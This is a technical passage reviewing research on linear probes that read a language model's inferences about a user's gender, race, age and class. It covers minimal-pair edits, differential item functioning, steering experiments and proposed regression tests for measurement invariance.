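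Price words raise the same difficulty. Luxury wording such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic category in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget wording such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16. If both kinds of wording were equally likely to change the category, luxury wording would come out this far ahead about once in 190 tries. Luxury wording may move the raw score further, or neutral messages may start closer to the upper category. For example, if a neutral message scored half a point below the upper category and a point and a half above the lower one, a one-point shift in either direction would change the category only for luxury wording. Comparing the average change in raw scores would distinguish these explanations.

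### Equal cues and a male starting point

The difference between a starting point and a slope is clearer in the gender probe's readings. The log odds for the two phrases about spouses were calculated for this report from rounded percentages.

| Wording | Read as male | Log odds | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 94% | +2.75 | – |
| "As a dad of three" | 99.6% | +5.5 | +2.75 |
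| "As a mum of three" | 50% | 0 | −2.75 |
| "My wife and I" | 95% | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| "My husband and I" | 97% | +3.5 | +0.7 |

In log odds, "dad of three" and "mum of three" move the score equally far in opposite directions. But "dad of three" raises the probability of "male" by about 6 percentage points, while "mum of three" lowers it by 44, so a dashboard showing probabilities would make the probe look nearly eight times as sensitive to mothers as to fathers. This difference comes entirely from the score of a neutral message. If that score were zero, the two phrases would read as 94 per cent male and 94 per cent female.

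The starting point loosely resembles an intercept, and the effect of a phrase loosely resembles a loading, although a loading is the effect of the construct itself, not of one phrase that reveals it. The equality also depends on which message is treated as neutral. If "As a parent of three" scored 1 logit less male than a message that didn't mention children, changing "parent" to "dad" would shift the score by 3.75 logits, and changing it to "mum" would shift it by only 1.75.

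As with the dashboard, the male default could come from the model or from the probe. When a commenter on *What gives you away* raised this, the author replied that the original probes were trained on equal numbers of men and women. The author also asked Llama directly whether the user was male or female after a neutral message, and it answered "male" 78 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the probe.

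Training a gender probe on balanced data places its boundary between the average man's conversation and the average woman's. A message with no evidence of gender may not fall on that boundary. For example, if the role-played women in the training data often revealed their gender and the role-played men rarely did, the probe would learn to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the user is a man.

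A model's direct answers about its user are also weak evidence. In the earlier age experiments, the same small model nearly always called its user a child. Similarly, when Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, asked three small models for their impression of "me", the models tended to answer "warm" and "competent", even about messages they had themselves written to sound cold or incompetent. A better test would be to retrain the gender probe on conversations in which men and women reveal their gender equally often, and see whether the default shrinks.

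The phrases about spouses suggest a different fault. The probe scores "My husband and I" about 0.56 logits more male than "My wife and I", although presumably most people who write "my husband and I" are women. It scores "I have a husband" as female. The post's author suspects that mentioning a gendered person shifts the score towards that person's gender, and that the effect depends on the phrasing. If this also happens in real conversations, a woman who writes "my husband and I" will get a more male score than a woman who doesn't mention a spouse. That would be DIF with gender as the target attribute and marital status as the grouping attribute.

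### The same edits in other models

The author retrained the probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and reran all 520 pairs. This gave 50 effects per model, one for each combination of ten kinds of edit and five attributes. The rank correlation between these effects and the original ones was 0.91 for Gemma, 0.88 for the larger Llama and 0.92 for OLMo.

The sizes of the effects varied more between models than their order did. The effect of emojis on the gender probe was 22.4 in Gemma, close to the original 23.4, but 9.9 in the larger Llama and 9.4 in OLMo. These figures are z-scores, which also depend on how much random edits move each probe, so they don't show how far the raw scores moved.

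The agreement between models may come partly from the training data. If all four sets of probes learned from the same role-played conversations, and the women in those conversations used more emojis, every probe would learn to associate emojis with women. This is plausible because Garg found that wording alone predicted gender in the 2024 conversations about as well as the published probes did. Counting the emojis in men's and women's training conversations would be an easy way to check.

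Steering provides some evidence that the gender reading affects the model's answers. In the turbulence example, the emoji made the advice focus more on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back towards "male" while keeping the emoji removed that emphasis. This is only one message, but changing the cue and the representation separately is a useful design.

### Feminine style and women's names

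Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, changed the whole style of writing instead of one feature. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real chatbot requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) in two styles. The style associated with women had more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we". The style associated with men was more direct. Van Koevering and Field gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

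For emails and job applications, the women-associated register generally led to plainer, less formal answers, though the pattern was weaker in Mistral. The differences were small. In a follow-up experiment with GPT-4, they were about a third of a US school grade in reading level for emails and just under half a grade for job applications.

Van Koevering and Field argue that the models weren't simply copying the style of the request, because that style explained little of the variation between answers. But the two versions of the requests differed by about 15 points on a formality scale and GPT-4's emails differed by about 3, so copying a fifth of the difference could account for the effect.

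In the follow-up, Van Koevering and Field compared register with a more explicit cue by adding "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to each request. They tested every combination of register and name. The name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or reading level of GPT-4's answers, but the effects of register remained.

Probes on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished the two registers with at least 96 per cent accuracy from the first layer onwards, and 98.8 per cent at best. The best probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached only 71.7 per cent. Van Koevering and Field averaged the activations over the whole request, which makes hedges scattered throughout it easier to detect than a single name at the end. The outputs in the name experiment came from GPT-4, so the name probe's low accuracy on Llama can't explain why names had no effect on those outputs.

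The register probe detects a difference that GPT-4 wrote into the text, so it isn't a gender probe either. A text-only classifier that looked for "maybe" and "isn't it" would probably do well too. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use register as a proxy for gender. They could test this by applying the register probe to requests that differ only in the name. If the model represents names and register along the same direction, women's names should move the score towards the women-associated register. Their evidence for a link is that both probes work best at layer 5, but two probes can read the same layer along unrelated directions.

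They also trained one register probe on requests with women's names and another on requests with men's names. The probes were almost equally accurate, at 97.8 and 97.6 per cent. This comes close to a comparison between groups, but similar accuracy doesn't establish invariance. To test for invariance, researchers would have to apply one probe to both sets of requests and compare the scores within each register.

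The rewritten requests may also differ in more than register. On a five-point scale of realism, raters gave the women-associated versions an average of 3.35, the men-associated versions 4.33 and real requests 4.37. Some of the effect may therefore come from the women-associated versions sounding less natural.

### From a cue's average effect to DIF

Suppose that a cue adds κ_g to the score of a message from group g, and that users in that group at level ξ of the construct include it in a share f_g(ξ) of their messages. Their expected score is then

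τ_g + λ_g ξ + κ_g f_g(ξ)

Minimal pairs estimate an average κ, and the 48 neutral messages don't belong to any group. DIF can arise because the cue's effect differs between groints or because the groups use the cue at different rates. If women use more emojis than men of the same social class, a socioeconomic probe that responds to emojis can give the two groups different scores even if an emoji has the same effect for both.

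Deas and McKeown provide a likely example with probes for a model's impression of a writer's competence. The probes gave lower competence scores to texts in African American Language, the variety of English associated with many African Americans, than to counterparts in mainstream English. In the training messages, the supposedly incompetent users wrote more informally, with words such as "gonna", and some of these forms are ordinary features of African American Language. A probe that treats these forms as signs of incompetence will underrate people who use them as part of their dialect. The comparison doesn't show whether a further change, such as a typo, would lower the score more in one dialect than in the other.

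Typos also occur at different rates in different groups. In *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015) studied 3,000 exam essays by native and non-native speakers of English. Among low-scoring essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, non-native writers misspelled more words than native writers with the same essay score. The gap closed as scores rose. Even a probe for writing ability that deducted the same amount for every typo would therefore show non-uniform DIF. It would underrate weak non-native writers relative to equally weak native writers, but treat strong writers in both groups alike.

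The goal should not be for a cue to have the same effect on a probe's score in every group. A non-native writer's misspelling may reflect limited English more than limited schooling, so an education probe might have to give it less weight than a native writer's to score equally educated writers equally.

### An experiment with typos

Testing this directly would require making the same edit in text written by different groups. *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning* (Schmitt, Holland and Dorans, 1992) describes a precedent in educational testing. In randomised differential item functioning (DIF) studies, researchers construct test items to check a suspected cause of DIF, instead of looking for patterns in existing items.

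For an education probe, researchers could recruit native and non-native English writers with the same range of schooling and have them write requests on the same topics. They would correct the spelling in each request, then make a second version with one standard typo, such as "recieve" for "receive". With S for the probe's raw score, they could fit

S = β₀ + β₁G + β₂C + β₃GC + β₄E

where G is 1 for non-native writers, C is 1 for the version with the typo, and E is years of schooling. β₁ is the gap between equally educated writers when neither makes a spelling mistake. β₂ is the effect of the typo for native writers, and β₃ is how much that effect differs for non-native writers. If the effect varied between writers with a standard deviation of half a logit, one pair from each of 200 writers per group would estimate β₃ to within about 0.1 logits.

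Researchers should also score the original requests, with the writers' own mistakes left in. The gap in probe scores between equally educated writers from different groups would then include the effect of how often each group makes mistakes, so this gap would matter in practice. Scoring the requests after a harmless edit, such as expanding contractions, would check whether any change to the text shifts the probe's score.

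The closest published experiment measures models' performance on benchmarks instead of probe scores. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added typos to questions in standard English and to versions that a program had rewritten to imitate non-native English. They tested four models on six benchmarks. If typos reduce performance equally in both kinds of English, the drop from typos and rewriting together should equal the sum of the drops from each alone. This was roughly true for maths problems, but the results on other benchmarks varied between models.

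Their figures also show that the choice of scale can change which version of English the typos appear to affect more. On maths problems in standard English, the heaviest typos reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 96.8 to 91.0 per cent. In the version imitating Arabic speakers' English, they reduced it from 71.7 to 64.6 per cent. The drop in the imitated version was slightly larger in percentage points (7.1 against 5.8), but less than a third as large in log odds (0.33 against 1.10). Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

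Heavy typos can also change what a message means. Human raters judged that 88 per cent of questions kept their meaning and key information with the lightest typos, but only 63 per cent did with the heaviest. With the rewriting alone, 60 to 73 per cent did, depending on which language it imitated. This is a reason to use text by real non-native writers.

Edits like these can affect advice as well as test scores. MIT News describes an experiment that altered patients' messages, for example by adding typos or slang. The altered messages made language models 7 to 9 per cent more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition themselves. The models also made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients. This could mean that the edits did more harm in women's messages or that women were already getting worse advice. Distinguishing the two would require estimating β₃ with the advice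 as the outcome and the patient's sex as the group.

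## When a user's stated identity and stereotyped interests disagree

Users sometimes state their identity to a chatbot but show interests stereotypically associated with another group. For example, a man might say he is a man and then ask about clothing design, which many people associate with women. If a gender probe then classifies him as a woman, the stereotyped interest has outweighed his stated gender. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied such conflicts in 14,000 conversations with three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

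The conversations cover 13 groups: four age groups, three genders, four racial groups, and high and low socioeconomic status. In the opening greeting, the user either states a group or gives no personal information. In each of the next six rounds, which are built from templates, the user mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asks for advice. The items are either neutral, such as bread and water, or associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men. Neplenbroek and colleagues gathered about 33 items per group, mostly from social science articles, but found none for non-binary people. In the clash conversations, the user states one identity and then mentions items associated with another.

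### Probes trained only on self-introductions

The probes were trained only on the greetings. Each has one class per group and a "no information" class for greetings that state no group. Like the 2024 reading probes, they use the activations after an added sentence about the user, such as "I think the race of this user is". The results give the share of conversations in which the probe predicted each class, averaged over the model's last five layers.

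The probes classified the greetings perfectly from the middle layers onwards, which is unsurprising because the greetings state the user's identity. Their readings of the later rounds are more informative, because a text-only classifier trained on the same greetings would never have seen "miso soup" and would have no reason to connect it with Asian people. If miso soup moves the probe towards "Asian", the connection probably comes from the language model. This argument doesn't apply to probes trained on the 2024 conversations, which could have learned such connections from GPT-3.5's role-play.

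The drawback is that a probe trained on single greetings is then applied to conversations of six rounds. After six neutral rounds from users who hadn't stated an identity, the probes should have returned "no information", but Gemma's gender probe classified 61 per cent of these users as male and 36 per cent as female, and its age probe classified all of them as children. Llama's age probe also classified 90 per cent as children, but its other probes and OLMo's probes almost always returned "no information". Gemma's activations may really come to encode an assumed gender as a conversation goes on, or they may drift into a region that the training greetings didn't cover.

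### Stereotyped interests without a stated identity

The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe classified the user as a member of the group, first with neutral items and then with items associated with that group. None of these users had stated an identity.

| Group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0 → 24.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Black | 28.1 → 87.0 | 0 → 13.2 | 0 → 0 |
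| Hispanic | 0 → 89.0 | 0 → 53.8 | 0 → 5.4 |
| White | 7.9 → 26.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Female | 35.6 → 92.6 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Male | 60.6 → 71.9 | 0.3 → 10.9 | 1.5 → 10.5 |
| Child | 100 → 99.8 | 90.4 → 94.8 | 0.9 → 35.5 |
| Teenager | 0 → 41.8 | 0 → 20.3 | 0 → 0.6 |
| Adult | 0 → 10.6 | 0 → 11.7 | 0.2 → 8.6 |
| Older adult | 0 → 21.2 | 0 → 0.6 | 0 → 2.0 |
| High status | 19.3 → 66.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
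| Low status | 77.0 → 85.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Stereotyped interests clearly affect Gemma's and Llama's representations of race and gender. The size of the effect is less certain because the neutral and stereotyped conversations differ in more than stereotypes. There were only six neutral items, none of them a character trait, so the neutral conversations were more repetitive and never included questions about being teased by friends or family. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a steering study that borrows these types of cue, has a tighter control because it keeps the topics of the assistant's turns the same in the neutral and stereotyped versions.

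### Why the differences between groups are not yet unequal loadings

In Gemma, Asian-associated items raised the probe's Asian reading by 91 percentage points, while White-associated items raised its White reading by only 18. Ceiling effects don't explain all such differences. The female reading rose by 57 points and the male reading by 11, and the gap is still wide on a log-odds scale, where the rises were 3.1 and 0.5. This pattern resembles that of a probe with a larger loading for some groups than for others.

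But here the groups are categories of the attribute being probed. "Asian" and "White" are two outputs of a single race probe, each with its own weights. To compare loadings, researchers would need a separate grouping attribute. For example, they could test whether an interest in clothing design shifts the gender probe's output as much for older users as for younger ones.

The stereotypes may also differ in strength. An item is strong evidence of membership in a group if members mention it much more often than other people do. One measure of this is

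weight = ln [P(item | group) / P(item | everyone else)]

Suppose that 20 per cent of Asian users and 2 per cent of other users mention miso soup, which gives it a weight of 2.3. If 60 per cent of White users and 40 per cent of others mention some other food, that food's weight is only 0.4. These rates are invented, but they show that a model that weighed the evidence perfectly could still produce very unequal rows in the table.

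Making the stereotypes equally informative would therefore require data on how often each group mentions each item, perhaps from a survey or from real conversations whose users reported their demographics. Researchers could then choose sets of items that together give equally strong evidence of group membership. The social science articles are a poor substitute for this data because Neplenbroek and colleagues accepted both stereotypes about a group and its actual preferences, and a food strongly stereotyped as belonging to a group can be weak evidence that a user is a member.

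If a probe is meant to measure the model's inference rather than the user's real group, the test items should instead be matched on what the model infers from them. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* recommends auditing cues in roughly this way, by asking the model to guess the user's group. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified Black users in 99.4 per cent of prompts that stated their race, 14.5 per cent of those in African American dialect, and under 2 per cent of those preceded by a real earlier conversation. Matching on these guesses would help test a probe, but it would hide any tendency of the model to overreact to one group's interests.

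### Stated identities that the stereotypes overrode

In Gemma, the probe's classifications of non-binary and White users matched their stereotyped interests more often than their stated identity, whatever the stereotype. When non-binary users mentioned items associated with men, the probe classified 56.4 per cent of them as male and 27.4 per cent as non-binary. When they mentioned items associated with women, it classified 59.8 per cent as female and 37.1 per cent as non-binary. When White users mentioned items associated with Asian people, it classified 68.0 per cent as Asian and 32.0 per cent as White. It classified every White user correctly after neutral conversations.

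In Llama, the probes' predictions mostly matched the user's stated identity, with gender the main exception. The gender probe classified 38.6 per cent of women as male when they mentioned items associated with men, and 28.6 per cent of men as female when they mentioned items associated with women. It classified non-binary users correctly more often than Gemma's probe did, with 77.2 per cent correct after male-associated items and 89.3 per cent after female-associated ones.

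The clash conversations also allow a comparison that isn't skewed by unequal stereotypes. Users with different stated identities mentioned items from the same list, so the cues were equally strong on average. The next table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe classified the user as the stereotyped race, with Gemma's figure before Llama's.

| Items associated with | Stated Asian | Stated Black | Stated Hispanic | Stated White |
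|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | – | 65.9 / 1.0 | 61.9 / 0 | 68.0 / 54.2 |
| Black people | 49.4 / 0 | – | 40.6 / 0 | 58.7 / 4.9 |
| Hispanic people | 70.0 / 1.0 | 74.2 / 0.8 | – | 59.1 / 37.4 |
| White people | 1.4 / 0 | 3.0 / 0 | 8.2 / 0 | – |

In Gemma, the choice of items mattered more than the stated identity. Hispanic-associated items overrode every other identity in most conversations, while White-associated items almost never did. In Llama, the stated identity mattered a great deal. Asian-associated items produced an "Asian" reading for 54.2 per cent of White users but hardly any Black or Hispanic users.

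Llama's result looks as if the cue had a larger effect in one group, but the White users also started closer to the probe's decision boundary. After neutral conversations, Llama's probe classified only 65 per cent of them as White and already classified 25 per cent as Asian. As with the single edits to neutral messages, only raw scores could show whether the cue shifted their scores further.

The same difficulty affects the result for non-binary users in Gemma. Male-associated items reduced correct readings by 57 percentage points for non-binary users, from 84.6 per cent, and by 30 points for women, from 98.9 per cent. In log odds, however, the drop was smaller for non-binary users (2.7) than for women (3.7). The log-odds figure for women is imprecise, because 98.9 per cent leaves only about three errors in 250 conversations, but there is no sign that the items had a stronger effect on non-binary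 users. Their larger percentage-point drop may have occurred mainly because Gemma's probe was less accurate for them to begin with, which is closer to a difference in intercepts than in loadings.

### Whether other measures agree with the probe

Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word. They compared the surprisal of words for each group after the same added sentence about the user, and counted the group with the lowest surprisal as the model's prediction. They also asked the models direct questions ("What is my race?") and indirect ones, such as a request for a story about the user at a cultural festival.

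Probes and surprisal can disagree even when the user has stated a gender and mentioned nothing stereotyped. These are the percentages of users whom each measure placed in their stated gender after six neutral rounds:

| Stated gender | Gemma: probe | Gemma: surprisal | Llama: probe | Llama: surprisal | OLMo: probe | OLMo: surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 98.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 100 | 8.9 | 99.6 |
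| Male | 99.8 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 65.2 | 81.2 | 99.6 |
| Non-binary | 84.6 | 8.4 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 42.2 | 72.0 |

OLMo's probe stopped classifying nearly all the women as female but still classified most of the men as male, although surprisal classified almost everyone in both groups correctly. The probe hardly ever classified these women as male, so most of its errors were presumably "no information", an option surprisal doesn't have. Both measures could be right if OLMo still treated "female" as the likeliest gender but its activations had come to resemble those after an uninformative greeting. In any case, the absence of a stereotype effect on the probe's "female" readings is weak evidence that OLMo ignores stereotypes about women, because the probe missed even women who had said they were women, and female-associated items raised the share of users classified as female by surprisal from 16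 to 74 per cent.

Surprisal is also an imperfect measure, because it depends partly on how common a word is, which gives each group its own intercept. Gemma's 8.4 per cent for non-binary users may partly reflect how rare the word "non-binary" is. When users had stated no race and mentioned only neutral items, the word with the lowest surprisal was "Black" in 98 per cent of Gemma's conversations and "White" in nearly all of Llama's. Researchers could remove a constant advantage of this kind by subtracting the surprisal each word has after an uninformative greeting.

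Asking the models directly about a user's identity revealed almost nothing about stereotyping. When users hadn't stated an identity, the models usually declined to guess, and they named the stereotyped group in at most 2.4 per cent of answers. Stereotyped content could also make a model less likely to repeat an identity the user had stated. Gemma correctly named the race of 72 per cent of Black users after neutral conversations, but of only 34 per cent after White-associated items, even though the probe still classified 97 per cent of them as Black.

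The indirect questions produced a clearer effect, but the probe readings didn't predict where it appeared. When the conversation included Asian-associated items but no stated race, the probe read "Asian" in 98.8 per cent of cases for Gemma, yet only 0.2 per cent of Gemma's indirect answers mentioned that group. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 and 25.8 per cent. A higher probe reading in one model than in another therefore doesn't mean that stereotypes affect the first model's answers more.

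Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted only explicit mentions of a group. Gemma sometimes described a festival that fit the user's race, such as Lunar New Year, without naming the race. Including such answers would instead count too many, since a model might set a story among Korean food stalls only because the user had been talking about Korean food.

In Llama, Hispanic-associated interests shifted the probe, surprisal and indirect answers strongly in the same direction, so the stereotype effect is unlikely to come from a fault in one measure. Where these measures disagree, researchers could run a configural test with four indicators: the raw probe score, the difference in surprisal, the indirect answers and one additional measure.

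### Steering towards an identity and towards "no information"

To counter the stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the user's stated identity in the clash conversations, using the probe's weights for that class as a steering vector at ten layers. The stated group then ranked first by surprisal in at least 90 per cent of conversations for 82 of the 90 combinations of model, stated group and stereotype. For non-binary users with male-associated interests, that share rose from zero to 98.4 per cent in Gemma. The share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned these users' stated gender rose from 27 to 73 per cent.

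Surprisal is a lenient test of this method because the probe learned its weights from activations after the added sentence, and surprisal measures how unexpected the next word is after that same sentence. Adding the weights may simply make that word more likely. At the highest strengths, one of Gemma's stories about a male user broke down into repeated phrases about a "son", one of the words that men used in the greetings.

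Steering also made the models mention the stated identity much more often than they did after neutral conversations. OLMo mentioned the race of White users in about 13 per cent of indirect answers after neutral conversations, but in about 90 per cent with stereotyped content and steering. For a few groups, steering had the opposite effect. When Hispanic users mentioned Black-associated items, it reduced the share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned their stated identity from 88 to 75 per cent. Steering mostly made the stated identity more prominent, which is different from removing the effect of the stereotype.

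For users who hadn't stated an identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards "no information", with much less success. After steering, Llama's indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often, rising from 34 to 42 per cent for Hispanic-associated items and from 26 to 32 per cent for Asian-associated items. The figures in neutral conversations were zero and 2 per cent, so steering moved the answers further from neutral.

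OLMo's surprisal shows a similar problem. In neutral conversations, "male" came first about 85 per cent of the time and "female" about 16 per cent. In female-associated conversations, steering raised the share in which "female" came first from 74 to 99 per cent, although a return to the neutral state would have lowered it towards 16 per cent. In male-associated conversations, steering lowered the share for "male" from 95 to 52 per cent, far below the neutral level.

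These failures suggest that "unknown" is not on the same scale as the other classes, so steering can't reach it by adding a fixed vector. A likely reason is that the "no information" class was trained on greetings such as "How are you doing?", while the other classes were trained on greetings such as "I'm a woman". The class may partly detect that the user hasn't described herself, and steering toward it needn't remove what the model has inferred from her hobbies.

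Even if "unknown" does lie between "male" and "female", adding the same vector for everyone is the wrong operation. A user with strongly female-associated interests needs a large push to reach the middle, and a user with neutral interests needs none. A better test would reset each user's position on the scale:

h′ = h − [u·(h − h₀)]u

Here u is the unit vector from male to female, and h₀ is the average activation in neutral conversations, where no gender is stated. The formula gives every user the neutral value along u and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the answers then resembled those in neutral conversations, "unknown" would be a position on the gender scale. If they didn't, the model might represent its certainty about a user's gender separately from the gender it has inferred, and a probe would need a second score to measure that certainty.

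## Probes tested on names, occupations and combined identities

Most of the probes described so far were trained on text that gave the user only one attribute. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, published by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti in December 2025, varied three attributes at once.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 short messages in which the user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor), with all eight combinations equally common. Each message also mentions another person with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." For each attribute, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the last token of the message. They did this for four models, Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B.

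They measured accuracy by AUC, which for the class probe is the chance that a randomly chosen rich user scores higher than a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached at least 0.99 in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo.

### What balance does and does not remove

A class probe partly learns to detect men if most of the rich users in its training data are men. Balancing the messages by gender and race prevents this, but the intercepts may still differ between groups. The model's direction from poor to rich may overlap with its direction from Black to White, and the class probe could then score White users as richer.

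Messages that mention other people expose a different fault. A probe that responds to any gendered person in a message, as the replicated dashboard probe may have done with "My husband and I", would do badly on these messages.

A probe can have a high AUC and still have a large bias between groups. Suppose the class probe separates rich from poor users of the same gender by six standard deviations of its noise, but scores every woman 3.5 standard deviations too low. The probe is likely to misrank only pairs of a rich woman and a poor man. These make up a quarter of all pairs of rich and poor users, and the probe misranks about 4 per cent of them, so its AUC is still 0.99.

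### From stated identity to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes to messages in which the user mentioned only a name, a job or a possession. Like the probes trained only on self-introductions, these probes learned only from stated identities, so any link they make between "nanny" and women probably comes from the language model.

Magistral's probes classified names almost perfectly. The gender probe separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe separated surnames typical of Black and White Americans with an AUC of 0.984. Van Koevering and Field's probe did much worse on sign-off names, but it read an average over the whole request.

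For occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared probe scores for 50 jobs with US labour statistics. The rank correlation between the gender score and the share of women in the job was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The correlation between the class score and hourly wages was weaker, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen. With only 50 jobs, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.61, so it isn't clear how much worse Qwen's class probe is.

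These associations seem to come from the models' training text. OLMo's training data are public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could estimate how often the people doing each job in that text were women. These estimates correlated at 0.80 with the gender that OLMo's probe assigned to each job.

The occupations would also allow a rough test for gender bias in the class probe. Jobs done mostly by women often pay less, so a probe that scored jobs as poorer because women do them would still correlate with wages. Researchers could regress the class score on both the wage and the share of women in each job. If jobs with more women scored lower than other jobs with the same wage, the class probe would be responding to gender.

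### Whether cars, clothes and music measure the same class

The third set of indirect cues consisted of 59 items in seven categories. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had rated these items for gender, race and class. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items from the same category whose ratings clearly differed, and checked whether the probe ordered each pair as the survey respondents had. Random ordering would get half of the pairs right.

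GPT-OSS matched people on 80 per cent of pairs for gender and race, and on 68 per cent for class. These are the percentages for class:

| Category | GPT-OSS | Magistral | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 88.9 | 88.9 | 55.6 | 72.2 |
| Food | 81.8 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| Jobs | 78.3 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Sport | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Names | 64.7 | 70.6 | 94.1 | 58.8 |
| Music | 52.6 | 84.2 | 63.2 | 89.5 |
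| Clothes | 51.2 | 82.9 | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| All pairs | 68 | 74 | 70 | 68 |

(The totals for Magistral, Qwen and OLMo follow from the category figures and the numbers of pairs they imply.)

If we treat the categories as indicators of one construct, the model's representation of the user's class, clothes look useless in GPT-OSS and good in Magistral. Vehicles are among the best indicators in those two models and the worst in Qwen. But the four totals are within about six points of each other, which suggests that much of the variation between categories is noise. The vehicle figures come from 18 pairs drawn from seven vehicles, so misplacing one vehicle could change the result by up to 33 points.

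Clothes may also be a poor indicator of class because they strongly indicate gender. The class probe might partly be measuring whether a garment is associated with men or women, as a tuxedo or a blouse is. Survey respondents rated every item on class, gender and race, so researchers could check this by regressing the probe's class score on all three ratings together.

Perfect agreement with people would not show that the categories measure one thing. A model could have one feature for expensive cars and an unrelated one for expensive clothes, and the probe could rank the items in both categories correctly by using both. A configural test needs several scores for each person. Researchers could ask a few hundred men and women what they drive, wear, eat and listen to, turn each answer into a separate message, and fit a one-factor model to the class scores in each group.

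Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, offer some evidence that different kinds of cue lead to different content inside a model. They used sentences from real clinical notes, so the person described was a patient, not the user. They trained one set of race probes on sentences that stated the patient's race and another on sentences that only implied it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. They then found the words in the model's vocabulary closest to each probe's direction.

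The probes for stated race pointed to words such as "Asian" and "African", and the probes for implied race pointed to particular places. In all three models, the probe for implied "White" race pointed to Russia, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in these notes. Such a probe might work well in the same hospital but fail on White patients from other places, such as Ohio.

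Hu and colleagues found some overlap between the neurons associated with the two kinds of probe, and they describe the pathways as partly shared. They didn't report how well a probe trained on stated race works on implied race. That would be a better test than comparing directions, because probes with very different weights can still give correlated scores, as the experiment with seven personas showed.

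### The class probe among Black women

Neither Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's paper nor its supplement breaks down a probe's scores by the other attributes, so we don't know whether the class probe gives poor Black women the same scores as poor White men. The balanced messages could be used to test this, since there are about 312 for each combination of gender, race and class.

With S for the raw score of the class probe on messages it wasn't trained on, researchers could fit

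S = β₀ + β₁C + β₂W + β₃B + β₄WB + C(β₅W + β₆B + β₇WB)

where C is 1 for rich users, W is 1 for women and B is 1 for Black users. The coefficients β₂ to β₄ measure differences in intercept, and β₅ to β₇ measure differences in loading. Among poor users, the gap between Black women and White men is β₂ + β₃ + β₄.

In this test, the difference between two of the eight combinations would have a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations of the noise. An AUC of 0.99 implies a gap between rich and poor of at least 3.3 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed, so the test would easily detect a bias a tenth of that size. Researchers would have to allow for messages built from the same template, which aren't independent observations.

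A pass would still be limited evidence, because the model has little to infer when a user says "I'm poor". A harder test would pair every name with every occupation, so that Jamal, Connor and Molly each appear as a nurse, a banker and a plumber in separate prompts. If the class probe measures only the class implied by a job, it should give people with the same job equal scores. If their scores differ, either the model has inferred a different class from the name or the probe is responding to the name directly, and researchers would need evidence from the model's answers to tell which.

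The coefficient β₄ is the part specific to Black women, beyond what their gender and race contribute separately. Audits often look for such effects by checking whether a combined group fares worse than each of its parts. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this doesn't work. If a probe scores women 0.3 too low and Black users 0.4 too low, and the two biases add, it will score Black women 0.7 too low. That is worse than either bias alone, even though β₄ is zero.

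To measure how often this misleads auditors, Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions between attributes. The usual criterion flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations per dataset. Their method, which compares each combination with the sum of its parts, flagged an average of 0.09. When they planted real interactions, their method found 84 per cent of them, while the usual criterion found 32 per cent even with a better significance test.

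They then had 13 open models fill in questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas. The new method flagged 3.0 per cent of the combinations on average, and the largest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation. The same two attributes were confused in the role-played conversations for the 2024 dashboard. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* also found an interaction between attributes, as race and gender cues together changed answers by less than the sum of their separate effects.

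A purely additive bias still violates measurement invariance. The Black women in the example get scores 0.7 too low whether or not there is an interaction. Researchers can use the interaction term to determine whether adding one constant for gender and another for race would correct the scores, or whether Black women need a separate correction.

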